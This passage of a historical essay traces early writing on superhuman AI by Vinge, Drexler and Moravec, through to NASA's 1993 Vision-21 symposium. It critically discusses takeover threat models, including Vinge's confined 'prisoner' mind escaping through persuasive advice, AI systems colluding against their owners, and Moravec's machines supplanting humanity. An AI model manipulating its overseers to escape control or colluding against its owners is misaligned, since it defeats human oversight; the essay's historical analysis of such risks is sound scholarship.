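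Vinge used "technological singularity" to mean the point at which people create something more intelligent than themselves and can no longer foresee what follows. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled von Neumann speaking of an "essential singularity" in history, brought about by ever faster progress. Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that this was "not quite the same thing", because his singularity was caused by a mind smarter than a human one. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that it had to be smarter "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative", which is nearly as strict as Good's 1965 definition.

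The idea started as a problem for writers. Vinge had run into it in the 1960s, when Campbell told him that nobody could write a story about a superhuman hero. By 1983 he thought it was troubling several of his colleagues. They could no longer extrapolate realistically to a future among the stars, he argued, because superhuman minds would arrive long before starships. An intelligible story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow technological progress. Vinge said in *Locus* that he had first used the term "singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, where it struck him that once machines reached human level, the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

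The comparison to a black hole is vivid but misleading. At the center of a black hole the equations of physics stop giving sensible answers, and no signal from inside can reach an observer outside. Those limits apply to everyone, whereas people who build a machine choose at least some of what goes into it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict her moves, but he can predict that she will win, because he knows what she is trying to do. Similarly, people might be able to say a good deal about a world with superhuman machines if they knew the machines' goals. A novelist has to describe particular events, which he still couldn't predict, but someone worried about the overall outcome would have more to work with.

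Vinge writes in the passage that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding," but he doesn't discuss control. His prediction could frighten or thrill readers, but it doesn't suggest anything they could do. In *True Names*, two years earlier, he had described a program with a badly chosen purpose, which is at least a problem a designer could fix.

Some reference works give the wrong date for Vinge's column. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* places it in January 1993, which would be two months before he gave his paper at a NASA symposium. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists the column under January 1983 and calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (2012), a post by a blogger who uses the name Socrates, includes a scan of the page from that issue. The error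 matters because it hides ten years in which the idea was in print and, as far as anyone has shown, no university researcher took it up from the column.

Vinge worked around the writer's problem in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a novel that *Analog* serialized. His characters were in suspended animation when the singularity came. They return to an Earth without people and argue over whether humanity became something greater or something killed it, but they never find out for certain. The novel offers both transcendence and extinction as explanations for the empty planet, which the column had not done.

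Other writers soon used the term more loosely. A character in a Marc Stiegler story, which *Analog* printed in 1989, names Vinge as the source but leaves out the superhuman mind, describing the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that keeping up "will overwhelm us". By 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was making fun of people who talked excitedly about the singularity and dismissed genetic engineering as "Obsolete". The idea had spread among science fiction readers, but the superhuman mind, the part that resembled Good's warning, was one of the first things to get lost.

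### Regulars, and a friendlier future

A fairly small group of people wrote about intelligent machines for *Omni*. *First Word (Omni, May 1985)*, an entry in Author Wars' magazine index, credits Minsky with that month's "First Word" column, and the index also credits him with the one for April 1983. Moravec contributed an essay on mobile robots, and in 1986 the magazine put Drexler's molecular machines on its cover. Most of them already knew one another through the space movement or MIT. *Omni* gave them a very large audience but brought in few outside critics.

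Moravec returned in November 1993 with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl. By then Moravec had published *Mind Children*, his book on machines as humanity's descendants. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) alternates between a story and a factual account of the technology. The story is set 20 to 50 years ahead and is about "you", aged nearly 90 and told that you have six months to live.

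The surgery had become gentler since 1979 and no longer removed any neurons. In the article, computer experts slide a fine comb into the corpus callosum, the bundle of half a billion fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. The comb has 100,000 teeth with 100,000 contacts each, or about twenty contacts for every fiber, for a total of 10 billion. A computer in a helmet monitors the traffic, builds a model of the brain from it, and gradually begins to send its own messages. When the brain dies, the computer carries on, and the article assures the reader, "It is you."

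They admitted that the comb would miss the brainstem and the cerebellum and that nobody knew how to join nerves to wires. A more basic difficulty is that some people are born without a corpus callosum and still have memories and personalities, so much of what makes up a mind evidently never has to cross it. A computer that perfectly predicted the signals crossing it might still contain little information about what went on in either hemisphere.

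The story has no rogue machines. The copied narrator remembers baseball statistics, enjoys simulated skin diving and excellent sex, outperforms everyone at the office, and leaves for a job with NASA exploring Pluto. His friends who still have bodies seem "just a little slow and dull". This is the future Moravec described in 1979, in which machines outclass people, but the story puts the reader in the position of a machine. The story leaves out what happens to people who can't afford the operation, and the nearest thing to a warning is a joke that eternity lasts only as long as you pay your utility bills.

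They also wrote that a typical computer of the time had about the brainpower of a housefly. In the *Analog* article, Moravec had expected human equivalence for a million dollars by about 1988. The comparison isn't exact, because a typical office machine cost far less than that. He and Pohl now expected computers with the necessary power early in the next century, but they didn't mention the earlier date, and nobody at *Omni* or *Analog* had the job of checking what had gone wrong with old predictions. A journal would have sent both articles to referees, who might have asked about the factor of 5 million or the missing software. Refereeing doesn't always prevent bad forecasts, though, and it might well have kept both articles out of print.

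### Who took the idea from these pages

With a circulation of a million, *Omni* could have introduced many people to the idea, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on it. The recollections that turn up are mostly about the magazine in general. On MetaFilter's *OMNI Magazine Downloadable from Internet Archive* (2012), a reader remembers getting a dozen battered copies as a teenager, just as she was discovering Gibson and "science proper". Reason's reviewer read *Omni* as a child, and the writer for The Awl recalls liking the short news items when he was twelve. None of them mentions a column about superhuman machines, and no similar recollection links *Omni* to the people who later founded institutes on AI risk.

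There is much better evidence of how readers responded to *True Names*, but they took up its shared online world or its secret identities rather than the Mailman, its artificial intelligence. Abbate quotes Mark Pesce, who helped create a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the web, as saying that he was one of those who devoted their careers to realizing Vinge's vision. The designers of Habitat, an early online world, put Vinge's face on its currency. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, read the novella in 1986 and two years later wrote a manifesto for using encryption to escape government control. In an essay from around 2009, Abbate observed that few people seemed to fear an attack by self-aware software.

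Stewart Brand is the clearest case of someone who met the singularity in Vinge's work and then passed it on. He first came across the idea in *Marooned in Realtime*, as he said when introducing Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, the version of the 1993 paper that *Whole Earth Review* printed.

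## What did Drexler and Moravec propose to do about machines smarter than people?

Drexler and Moravec, who had both written for *L5 News*, each published a book proposing what to do about superhuman machines, which Vinge had not done in his *Omni* column. Drexler wanted people to prepare early enough to keep control of the machines, while Moravec wanted people to build them quickly and accept them as heirs. Moravec knew Drexler's argument, because he had reviewed Drexler's book for *Technology Review* two years before his own came out (Moravec, 1986).

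### From proteins to *Engines of Creation*

Drexler first formally described his molecular machines in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Proteins already work as tiny machines inside cells. He argued that if engineers could design new proteins, they could use them to build a second generation of machines, and eventually to build things to exact atomic specifications. According to McCray, Drexler asked readers to treat this like early theory about computers, which worked out what computers could do without predicting their hardware.

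His book for general readers followed in 1986, with an introduction by Minsky. In the book, molecular nanotechnology depends on the assembler, a programmable device with a tiny arm that holds reactive molecules in place until they bond. Assemblers could build a huge range of products, including more assemblers.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) expected assemblers and artificial intelligence to speed each other up. Programs that do engineering would make assemblers quicker to design. Assemblers could then build computers that ran those programs about a million times faster than human engineers think, and the programs would design better assemblers and computers. He calculated that a group with sole use of such a system for one year could draw on a million years' worth of engineering.

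Assemblers would fill a gap in Good's 1965 argument by supplying, almost at once, the equipment his machine needed for experiments. But even if machines could do a million years' worth of design work quickly, some tests could not be sped up. Engineers might test a molecular gear in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether a device harms a forest over ten years would still take ten years.

### Machines that check one another

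Drexler worried about who would own advanced machines. He wrote that totalitarian states with no need for workers or soldiers "might well discard most of the population." He was more hopeful about the machines themselves, and thought engineers could make them trustworthy, "at least by human standards."

Drexler proposed to rely on redundancy. An AI system would have many parts, some making shaky guesses and others throwing out the bad ones, and the parts that rejected actions on ethical grounds would serve as a conscience. He borrowed from William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT, who had suggested modeling programs on the scientific community, with its proposers, supporters and critics. He also described an "Agora" in which many simple programs would sell one another services. Many people would write these programs, which would run on many computers, so no group could easily seize the whole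 system. Society could likewise use separate AI systems to check and balance one another.

Checks of this kind work when the checkers fail independently, so Drexler asked for many checkers with different designs. He said less about machines that might find it worthwhile to cooperate against their owners, although programs that can trade services could presumably agree to do this too. He also thought that very fast machines would behave better because they would have "more time for second thoughts." But Wiener had warned in 1960 that machines' speed stops people from intervening in time, and a machine that has longer to improve its plan won't necessarily choose a better goal.

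### Why Drexler would not stop the research

Drexler seriously considered how research on nanotechnology and AI might be halted. If a city or a country banned the research, others would carry on, and a more repressive state might take the lead. A worldwide treaty looked better to him, but he saw no natural place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, whereas ordinary biochemistry and computing lead in small steps to nanotechnology and AI. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic devices and software. Suppression by force would mean conquering countries armed with nuclear weapons and then trusting the conqueror.

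Drexler also rejected a secret crash program, because the Soviet Union would learn of it and might attack first. He thought a balance of power would not hold when "a lag of a single day could be fatal." He concluded that the democracies should stay ahead by a margin "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", while threatening nobody, and he called whoever was ahead the "leading force". He did want activists to press for delay in selected areas, so that defenses would come before the dangerous devices they guarded against.

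This strategy conflicts with his own reasons for rejecting a treaty. If "some hacker in a basement" could be close to a breakthrough without anyone knowing, the democracies cannot know how large their lead is, or how cautious they can be without losing it. The promise to threaten nobody is also hard to reconcile with the previous chapter of his book. There he expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and probably to use it to stop opponents from catching up.

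### Limits, sealed laboratories and shields

The disaster Drexler most wanted to prevent was the escape of a single assembler that could copy itself and was designed to spread. He expected a dangerous period, since such a device would be much simpler to design than a defense against it, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He proposed several ways to get through it:

- **Built-in limits.** An assembler could carry a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or depend on a special "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Spare copies of its instructions would let it correct errors, so that it could not evolve.
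- **Limited assemblers.** The public would get machines that made houses, cars or toothbrushes, and nothing that their programs did not include.
- **Sealed laboratories.** Anyone could design and test dangerous devices inside a thumb-sized unit whose work space was no wider than a human hair. Breaking into it would set off a charge that burned the contents. Information could come out, but no device could.
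- **Active shields.** Automated defenses would hunt down stray replicators, as white blood cells hunt germs.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. NASA's summer study had already suggested generation limits, infertile factories and predators for much larger machines, and had predicted a black market in kits to undo the limits. Drexler shared that concern and called theft a game "against intelligent opponents". He described secrecy and sealed laboratories as delaying tactics and thought people would eventually need the shields.

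Drexler argued that shields were possible because living things have defended themselves against molecular invaders for a billion years. He admitted that these defenses often fail. A species can survive a disease that kills many of its members, but a shield around the only inhabited planet would have to be more reliable, because one failure might end the human species.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge admired *Engines of Creation* but did not think its precautions would work on a superhuman mind. He understood Drexler to argue that people could confine such a machine with rules or physical barriers, then examine its results and use them safely. He called this idea Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

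He argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little contact with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Given some years to plan, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

Drexler's best-developed safeguard, the sealed laboratory, does not carry over from assemblers to AI. It works on a replicator because a replicator is not intelligent enough to talk anyone into opening the door, so letting information out does no harm. But people would confine a superhuman mind in order to get information from it, and Vinge's prisoner escapes through the information it gives out.

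But the prisoner's position is weaker than Vinge made it look. His masters could switch him off between questions. They could ask only for answers that are easier to check than to find, such as mathematical proofs, and refuse any advice they did not understand. Drexler's plan similarly required a public review of each new design before anyone could build it outside the sealed laboratories. These precautions would make the machine less useful, but it might still be worth having.

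Vinge argued against built-in rules such as Asimov's because of that loss of usefulness. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favor the dangerous kind. He offered no evidence for the size of the handicap. If it is large, careful builders can accept it only if they are far enough ahead. Drexler thought the democracies could keep such a lead. Vinge thought the advantages of automation were so compelling that anyone who held back would only let someone else get there first.

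### Public fact-finding

Drexler doubted that existing institutions could judge whether a replicator was safe or answer the question "Can we trust this AI system?" Experts met in private or argued in the press. He proposed a "fact forum", based on the science court that Kantrowitz had been promoting. Each side would list what it saw as the key facts. A referee would then go through the lists with both sides to find statements they could agree on. A panel of technically trained outsiders, acceptable to both sides, would write opinions on the rest. The forum would not recommend policies.

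Kantrowitz had tried this at Berkeley on a dispute about birth defects and genetic hazards at the Love Canal chemical dump. Two scientists argued the case over several weeks before a panel of graduate students, and everyone agreed on eleven statements of fact. Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan all endorsed science courts while running for president, but none of them acted on the idea in office.

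Love Canal was an existing dump, so the advocates could argue over data from it. Drexler counted a statement as factual if an experiment or observation could in principle disprove it, but for a machine that nobody has built, the decisive observation may come only after people switch it on. His plan partly dealt with this problem, because he wanted panels to describe what nobody knew as well as what everybody accepted. An official finding that no one could say whether a machine would obey its makers might have been quite useful.

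Drexler also put hope in hypertext, the linking of documents by computer, because critics could attach corrections directly to a text. He gained many of his supporters through this interest.

### Who joined the Foresight Institute, and who paid

After the space activists, the Foresight Institute drew heavily on Silicon Valley's programmers. McCray traces part of this connection to Project Xanadu, a hypertext venture that Drexler consulted for. John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold design software, put money into Xanadu and took up nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*. He also had a business reason, since anyone designing atomically precise structures would need software. Mitch Kapor, a founder of the software company Lotus, was another early donor. James Bennett recalled that a more typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company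 went public and gave a few thousand.

Stewart Brand joined the Foresight Institute's board. The Global Business Network, a consulting group he had helped found, provided advice and contacts for Foresight's first major conference, at Stanford in October 1989. By 1993 the institute was offering prizes, named after Feynman, for work toward molecular machines. It also had some contact with universities. Drexler taught a course at Stanford in the spring of 1988, sponsored by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson.

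Christine Peterson thought programmers liked nanotechnology because "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits." Their support made Drexler independent of the grant system, and it meant much of his audience knew computers better than chemistry. As a student at MIT, the journalist Simson Garfinkel had come across a Nanotechnology Study Group made up of computer scientists. Its members assumed that if one drawing of a molecular gear would not work, another would.

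### What the chemists said

Brand invited Garfinkel to write up his doubts. *Whole Earth Review* printed the piece with a reply from Drexler and a rejoinder. Kevin Kelly, the magazine's editor, remarked that no critiques of the science had appeared in public discussion until then.

Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, reported that chemists at MIT objected to treating molecules as solid machine parts, because molecules bend and vibrate. A lone atom sticks to whatever it touches, so an arm that picked one up might lack the energy to release it. In cells, nearly every molecular fragment needs its own specially shaped protein to handle it, so a general-purpose arm looks doubtful. The chemist Rick Danheiser said that some structures in Drexler's designs could not possibly exist, though he welcomed the glamour that nanotechnology brought to chemistry.

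Drexler answered point by point. Large machines vibrate too, he wrote, and he had calculated the effect of heat on his designs. Assemblers would mostly handle small groups of atoms, using specialized tools that fitted a standard hand. Other devices would load the materials onto something like a conveyor belt, so the assemblers would not have to search for them. As for the supposedly impossible structures, a ring of four carbon atoms is unstable mainly because it reacts with its neighbors, and inside a machine it would touch only what the designer put there. He telephoned Danheiser, who agreed with him on that point.

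Garfinkel then asked what would put the parts on the belt, which Drexler had already explained. His stronger question was how a few kinds of tool could make a wide variety of products. Drexler had said that a long series of simple operations can produce something complicated, as in a factory. This is true of factories, but they were disputing whether chemistry allows it. Garfinkel also complained that nobody can prove that a thing cannot exist. If he refuted one arrangement of atoms, Drexler could always offer another.

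Drexler defended this approach by citing the British Interplanetary Society, which had argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. The example is fair, but O'Neill's colonies had also been judged physically possible, and nobody built them. Drexler made a more cautious case in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Open Philanthropy (2015) wrote that *Engines of Creation* had used "a less conservative standard of proof" and discussed a wider range of possibilities.

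He also told Garfinkel's readers, "I have not advocated nanotechnology, I have advocated understanding it." *Engines of Creation* partly supports this, since it has a chapter on destruction. But readers who doubted assemblers had a reason to dismiss the book's warnings about AI as well, although the chemists had not disputed them. Machine intelligence does not need assemblers, so without them Drexler would lose his quickest route to the millionfold speed, but the rest of his argument about AI would still hold.

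### Moravec's ten trillion operations

Moravec's book came out in 1988 from Harvard University Press, a more respectable publisher than *Analog*. In it he redid his earlier calculation of the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system, which detects edges and motion in an image. Based on robot vision programs that did the same job, he estimated that this took a billion operations a second. He then scaled up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations a second. The computers available to him managed about a million, so they were ten million times too slow.

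Moravec extended a chart of falling prices and expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the required power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled the personal computer's price as $10,000. By 2004 Virginia Tech had built such a supercomputer, earlier and for less money than he had predicted, by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. It performed more than ten trillion operations a second.

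Moravec's hardware forecast was impressive, but it did not show that a humanlike mind would follow. Virginia Tech owned a computer with the processing power he had equated with a human brain's, and had no humanlike mind to run on it. By then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations per second, because he now scaled by volume and neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina.

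A tenfold change hardly affected Moravec's dates, because at the rate of falling prices he had used in *Analog*, a tenfold error shifts them by only five years. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which might leave machines short by ten orders of magnitude. Even that gap would close in fifty years if prices kept falling at the same pace. Software remained the weak point of Moravec's forecast, as it had been in 1979.

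### Machines as heirs

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny." People inherit genes and also a culture, kept in brains, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes do, but it has always needed human beings to carry it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can continue without people, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job." Moravec regarded these machines as our descendants because they would carry on our culture, where most human evolution was already happening.

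The biology is reasonable, but the comparison between machines and children is doubtful. A conqueror who keeps the library also inherits a culture, but the people he drove out would not call him their child. Parents can usually accept being surpassed because they care about their children and expect some care in return. Moravec's machines would take over by outcompeting people, and that competition would not select for machines that are kind to the people they displace.

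In a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and asked why anyone should rush to build them. He answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable." He repeated his warning from *Analog* about viruses and asteroids and added a reason for growing fast. Larger disasters are rarer, he argued, and a bigger and more capable culture can survive larger ones, so "by growing rapidly enough, a culture has a finite chance of surviving forever."

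The mathematics of that last sentence is correct. If a culture faces a 10 percent risk of destruction every century, its chance of surviving fifty centuries is about half a percent, and the chance keeps falling toward zero after that. If growth instead halves the risk each century, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent.

The argument is wrong about who survives. If machines replace people in the first century, the 81 percent applies to the machines' survival. A plan to protect people would have to count the takeover as one of the disasters. Moravec's examples don't support much hurry either. Asteroids large enough to end civilization are very rare, and the Sun will not swell up for billions of years, so spending another century making the machines safe would add almost nothing to those risks. An engineered virus or a war might justify more haste, but faster technology can also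 make those dangers worse.

He was also inconsistent about how much choice people had. He argued that they had very little, but ended the book by saying that they had gained enough foresight to guide evolution and should use it to gain more.

Joseph Weizenbaum, by then retired from MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who did not call for harming anyone and hoped people would be able to move their own minds into machines. But it is partly right, because the book treats the disappearance of a whole population as progress on the grounds that something more capable takes its place. Moravec was gentler in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, where he left it to the reader's point of view whether humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself.

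### What each of them passed on

Drexler passed on the practice of designing safeguards for a technology years before anyone could build it. The Foresight Institute later published another account of limited assemblers, in which Ralph Merkle called for regulating machines that copy themselves. Drexler himself later turned to AI risk. *Eric Drexler*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his approach Comprehensive AI Services. Like the Agora, it relies on many specialized systems instead of a single general-purpose one. His idea of assemblers also lasted. In *For FAI*, a later online discussion of AI risk, commenters treated molecular nanotechnology as a familiar example of what a superhuman machine might invent, and some wondered whether citing such a disputed technology helped their case.

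Moravec's influence is easiest to prove for his numbers, since Vinge cited *Mind Children* for its hardware trend. Vinge did not welcome machines as humanity's heirs, as Moravec did, and thought a world after human beings could be "pretty bad". But Moravec had also made it respectable, at least among these readers, to ask whether human survival was the goal, a question Good had raised in 1970 with his zombie world. Even Vinge, while imagining godlike machines that would grant every safe wish, added in parentheses that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

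## What happened at NASA's 1993 symposium, and how did Vinge's paper spread from it?

Vinge and Moravec both spoke at Vision-21, a symposium on March 30 and 31, 1993, at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. Vinge's paper there became the usual reference for the technological singularity, and it has carried a NASA credit ever since. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), record who organized the event, who came, and what the audience said to Vinge and Moravec, who both expected machines to take over.

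### The volunteers at NASA Lewis

A small group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland ran Vision-21 as volunteers. One of them, Marc Millis, argued that a new technology improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its physical limits. By then, the organization that grew up with it is too specialized to consider alternatives. Mastering sails, for example, did not lead shipbuilders to steam. The volunteers wanted a place within Lewis to discuss replacement technologies before anyone had a budget for them. They had held one earlier symposium, in 1990, and Millis admitted that nobody could yet trace a breakthrough to their work.

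For smaller meetings at the center, the group used a worksheet that asked listeners to list what was good and what was interesting about an idea before its weak points. Millis asked the symposium audience to listen in the same spirit, "not as a master searching for things to fix." This is a fair way to protect a half-formed idea for a rocket engine, but it is less suitable for a forecast of human extinction, because an audience most needs to discuss the weak points and dangers of such a forecast.

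According to the catalog record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organizers wanted to encourage thinking across disciplines about the exploration and development of space "over the next thousand years". This official purpose had little to do with machine intelligence. The record gives the location as Lewis itself, but the foreword to the proceedings names the hotel.

The organizers chose four keynote speakers because each had made major contributions in two fields. Moravec was a roboticist who had also worked on orbital tethers, the skyhooks he had once described in *L5 News*. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who wrote science fiction. Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center studied Mars and remotely controlled robots, and she had recently tested one under the ice of an Antarctic lake. Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality, worked on its art and its engineering.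 The committee thus counted Vinge's novels as a qualification, and it did not invite him to warn anyone about machines.

The attendee list has 75 names, but it begins at the letter D and leaves out Sheila Bailey, who chaired the event, so the first page is probably missing and the true number was somewhat higher. Thirty-five people listed themselves as NASA Lewis staff, and another ten worked for two of its contractors, Sverdrup and Analex. Apart from Moravec, nobody on the list came from a major AI laboratory. Most of the people who heard Vinge's paper worked on engines, power systems and aerospace software.

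The meeting was "NASA-sponsored" in that a directorate at Lewis backed it, together with the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and the agency printed the proceedings that December. This did not mean that NASA had checked the papers or agreed with them. The proceedings do not mention referees, though Vinge thanked two colleagues for discussing his draft and referred to an informal reviewer. The same volume includes a proposal from Scotter R&D, an Ontario company, to organize the survey and eventual colonization of the Milky Way.

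Neither Vinge nor Moravec cited NASA's 1980 summer study, although they were writing for the same agency about closely related dangers.

### Vinge's case for a runaway

The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways. Engineers might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up." Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

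Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. Four independent routes, each with an even chance of success, would give about a 94 percent chance that at least one would work. But he also wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, so they are not independent. If hardware stalled, all three would probably fail, leaving only the biological route, about which he wrote very little.

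Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he expected hardware improvements to level off early in the new century because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever become self-aware. This made his forecast easier to test than most, since readers could watch for the leveling off without waiting until 2030.

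Vinge explained the runaway by comparing how quickly different processes solve problems. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, over generations, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such mental trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals, and developments that seemed a million years away would probably arrive within a century. This comparison does more than Good's paragraph to explain why progress would speed up. But a fast thinker with a wrong picture of the world would reach wrong answers sooner, and correcting the picture takes observation, which may be slow.

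After quoting Good, Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea to its "most disturbing consequences". An ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison directly attacked Good's hope for a docile machine, and was sharper than Wiener's remark about slaves and masters. But it is incomplete, because rabbits did not design people, while engineers will have at least some influence over a machine's goals. Vinge's analogy does not address whether they can use that influence well.

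He expected the first such machine to surprise even its makers. He imagined them protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In the panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how anyone could design an algorithm more intelligent than himself. Vinge answered that people would have to weaken the word "design". He said builders of the largest systems were already letting their tools produce partial solutions and picking the ones that worked. The resulting creature "would not be understood by the critters that made it."

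Moravec agreed. He said that programmers in the 1970s had written robot vision programs by hand, with a few settings to adjust. The programs that now worked best had several thousand settings, which a second program adjusted by trial and error. Wiener had warned in 1960 that designers of learning machines would no longer understand how the machines reached their conclusions. The panel treated the same fact as good news because it explained how people could build something cleverer than themselves, and nobody in the transcript connected it with the problem of control.

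### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such work would only ensure that somebody else made the advances first. The only such law he cited was the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

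This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against all countries stopping together, which is the case he said it covered. If every government believed that the machine would end the human era, being the first to build it would not be an advantage. The race makes sense only if some governments doubt the danger or expect to control the machine, so the argument depends on beliefs that can change. Vinge partly admitted this a little later, when he compared the singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger. He wrote that people were the initiators and could set the starting conditions, though it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

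Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity," a mind that is also better in kind. His example was a dog whose mind runs a million times faster than normal. It would live through a thousand years in about nine hours, but Vinge doubted that it would gain any human insight. The distinction is useful because hardware alone might produce the first kind but not the second. He thought most speculation had been about the weak kind only, and his own argument that nobody could confine a superhuman mind also used a prisoner whose only advantage was speed.

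Vinge could imagine outcomes worse than extinction. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals. A superhuman civilization would still want minds of about human ability to run its equipment, and it might build some that cared only about their task, with a dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital. Those might be the nearest thing left to human beings. Vinge was asking what sort of minds would exist and whether their lives would be worth having, while most earlier writers had asked whether people would survive.

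Vinge found one hopeful idea in Good, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He reported that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. He couldn't find where Good had published it. Even with help from people on the internet, he had found only related articles by other writers. In his reference list, he asked for help in place of giving a citation, and said he clearly remembered hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s. If he remembered correctly, an idea of Good's had reached him a quarter of a century or more before he quoted the 1965 paper, but he was recalling it after about thirty years.

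### A gentler route, perhaps

Vinge wrote that other routes to superhuman minds mattered too, though people usually imagine an AI project. He counted computer networks and closer links between people and machines as intelligence amplification, or IA, which was already happening without much notice. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

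He expected IA to be much easier than AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Engineers could add to that mind without first finding out how it works. He proposed a list of projects, including:

- Chess tournaments that admit teams of a person and a computer, to see whether the pair can beat either one alone.
- Decision aids that take guidance from the user as well as giving it.
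- Software that keeps a committee's attention on its task and separates each member's expertise from his ego.
- A direct link to the brain for stroke patients. Even 100 bits a second would help people who otherwise had to choose from menus.
- Experiments that connect the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural circuits.

Vinge thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He believed the computer systems of the time would already have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators had not advised one another on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups.

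Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he wrote that all he was sure of was that it gave people more options. His informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people carry the habits of a violent evolutionary past, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon." Even an internet that woke up along with everybody on it could be a nightmare, he wrote, citing a novel that had imagined one.

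These doubts are reasonable, but Vinge may have given up too early. The objection about an elite applies only if few people get the technology, and a government could at least try to spread it. Amplified people would also start out with human loyalties, and there would probably be many of them, improving gradually. His hope for a kinder machine conflicts with his own argument that machines restrained enough to be safe would lose out to less restrained ones. The same competition would presumably work against a machine built to be gentle.

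Finally, Vinge asked what people should want if they could have anything. He answered that they should become their own successors and treat kindly anyone who stayed behind. But a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a tape loop, and one that kept growing would end up with little in common with the person it had been. Superhuman minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves, making it unclear where one ended and another began. He concluded that the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil."

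This was a strange conclusion for the paper, because whatever ethics might suit merged minds, the people alive when they appeared would still be separate individuals who could be killed or mistreated. A few pages earlier, Vinge had called the possible outcomes "pretty bad" without relying on a new ethics.

### Moravec's two papers

Moravec gave one talk and led one workshop, and the two papers he wrote for them do not fit together well. In "The Universal Robot" he gave a timetable:

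- From 2000 to 2010, general-purpose robots would have the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine", and do exactly what their programs told them.
- From 2010 to 2020, robots would learn from built-in signals for pain and pleasure. One that kept banging its elbow while chopping beef would gradually change hands.
- From 2020 to 2030, they would rehearse a job in simulation before doing it, and might be as smart as monkeys.
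- From 2030 to 2040, engineers would combine the simulators with reasoning programs, and the robots would have most human abilities.

Moravec began with the puzzle of why programs could prove theorems about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He explained that animals had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution had made people extremely good at both. Rational thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people were not very good at it, but until recently they had no competition to reveal this. Existing programs also lacked common sense, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

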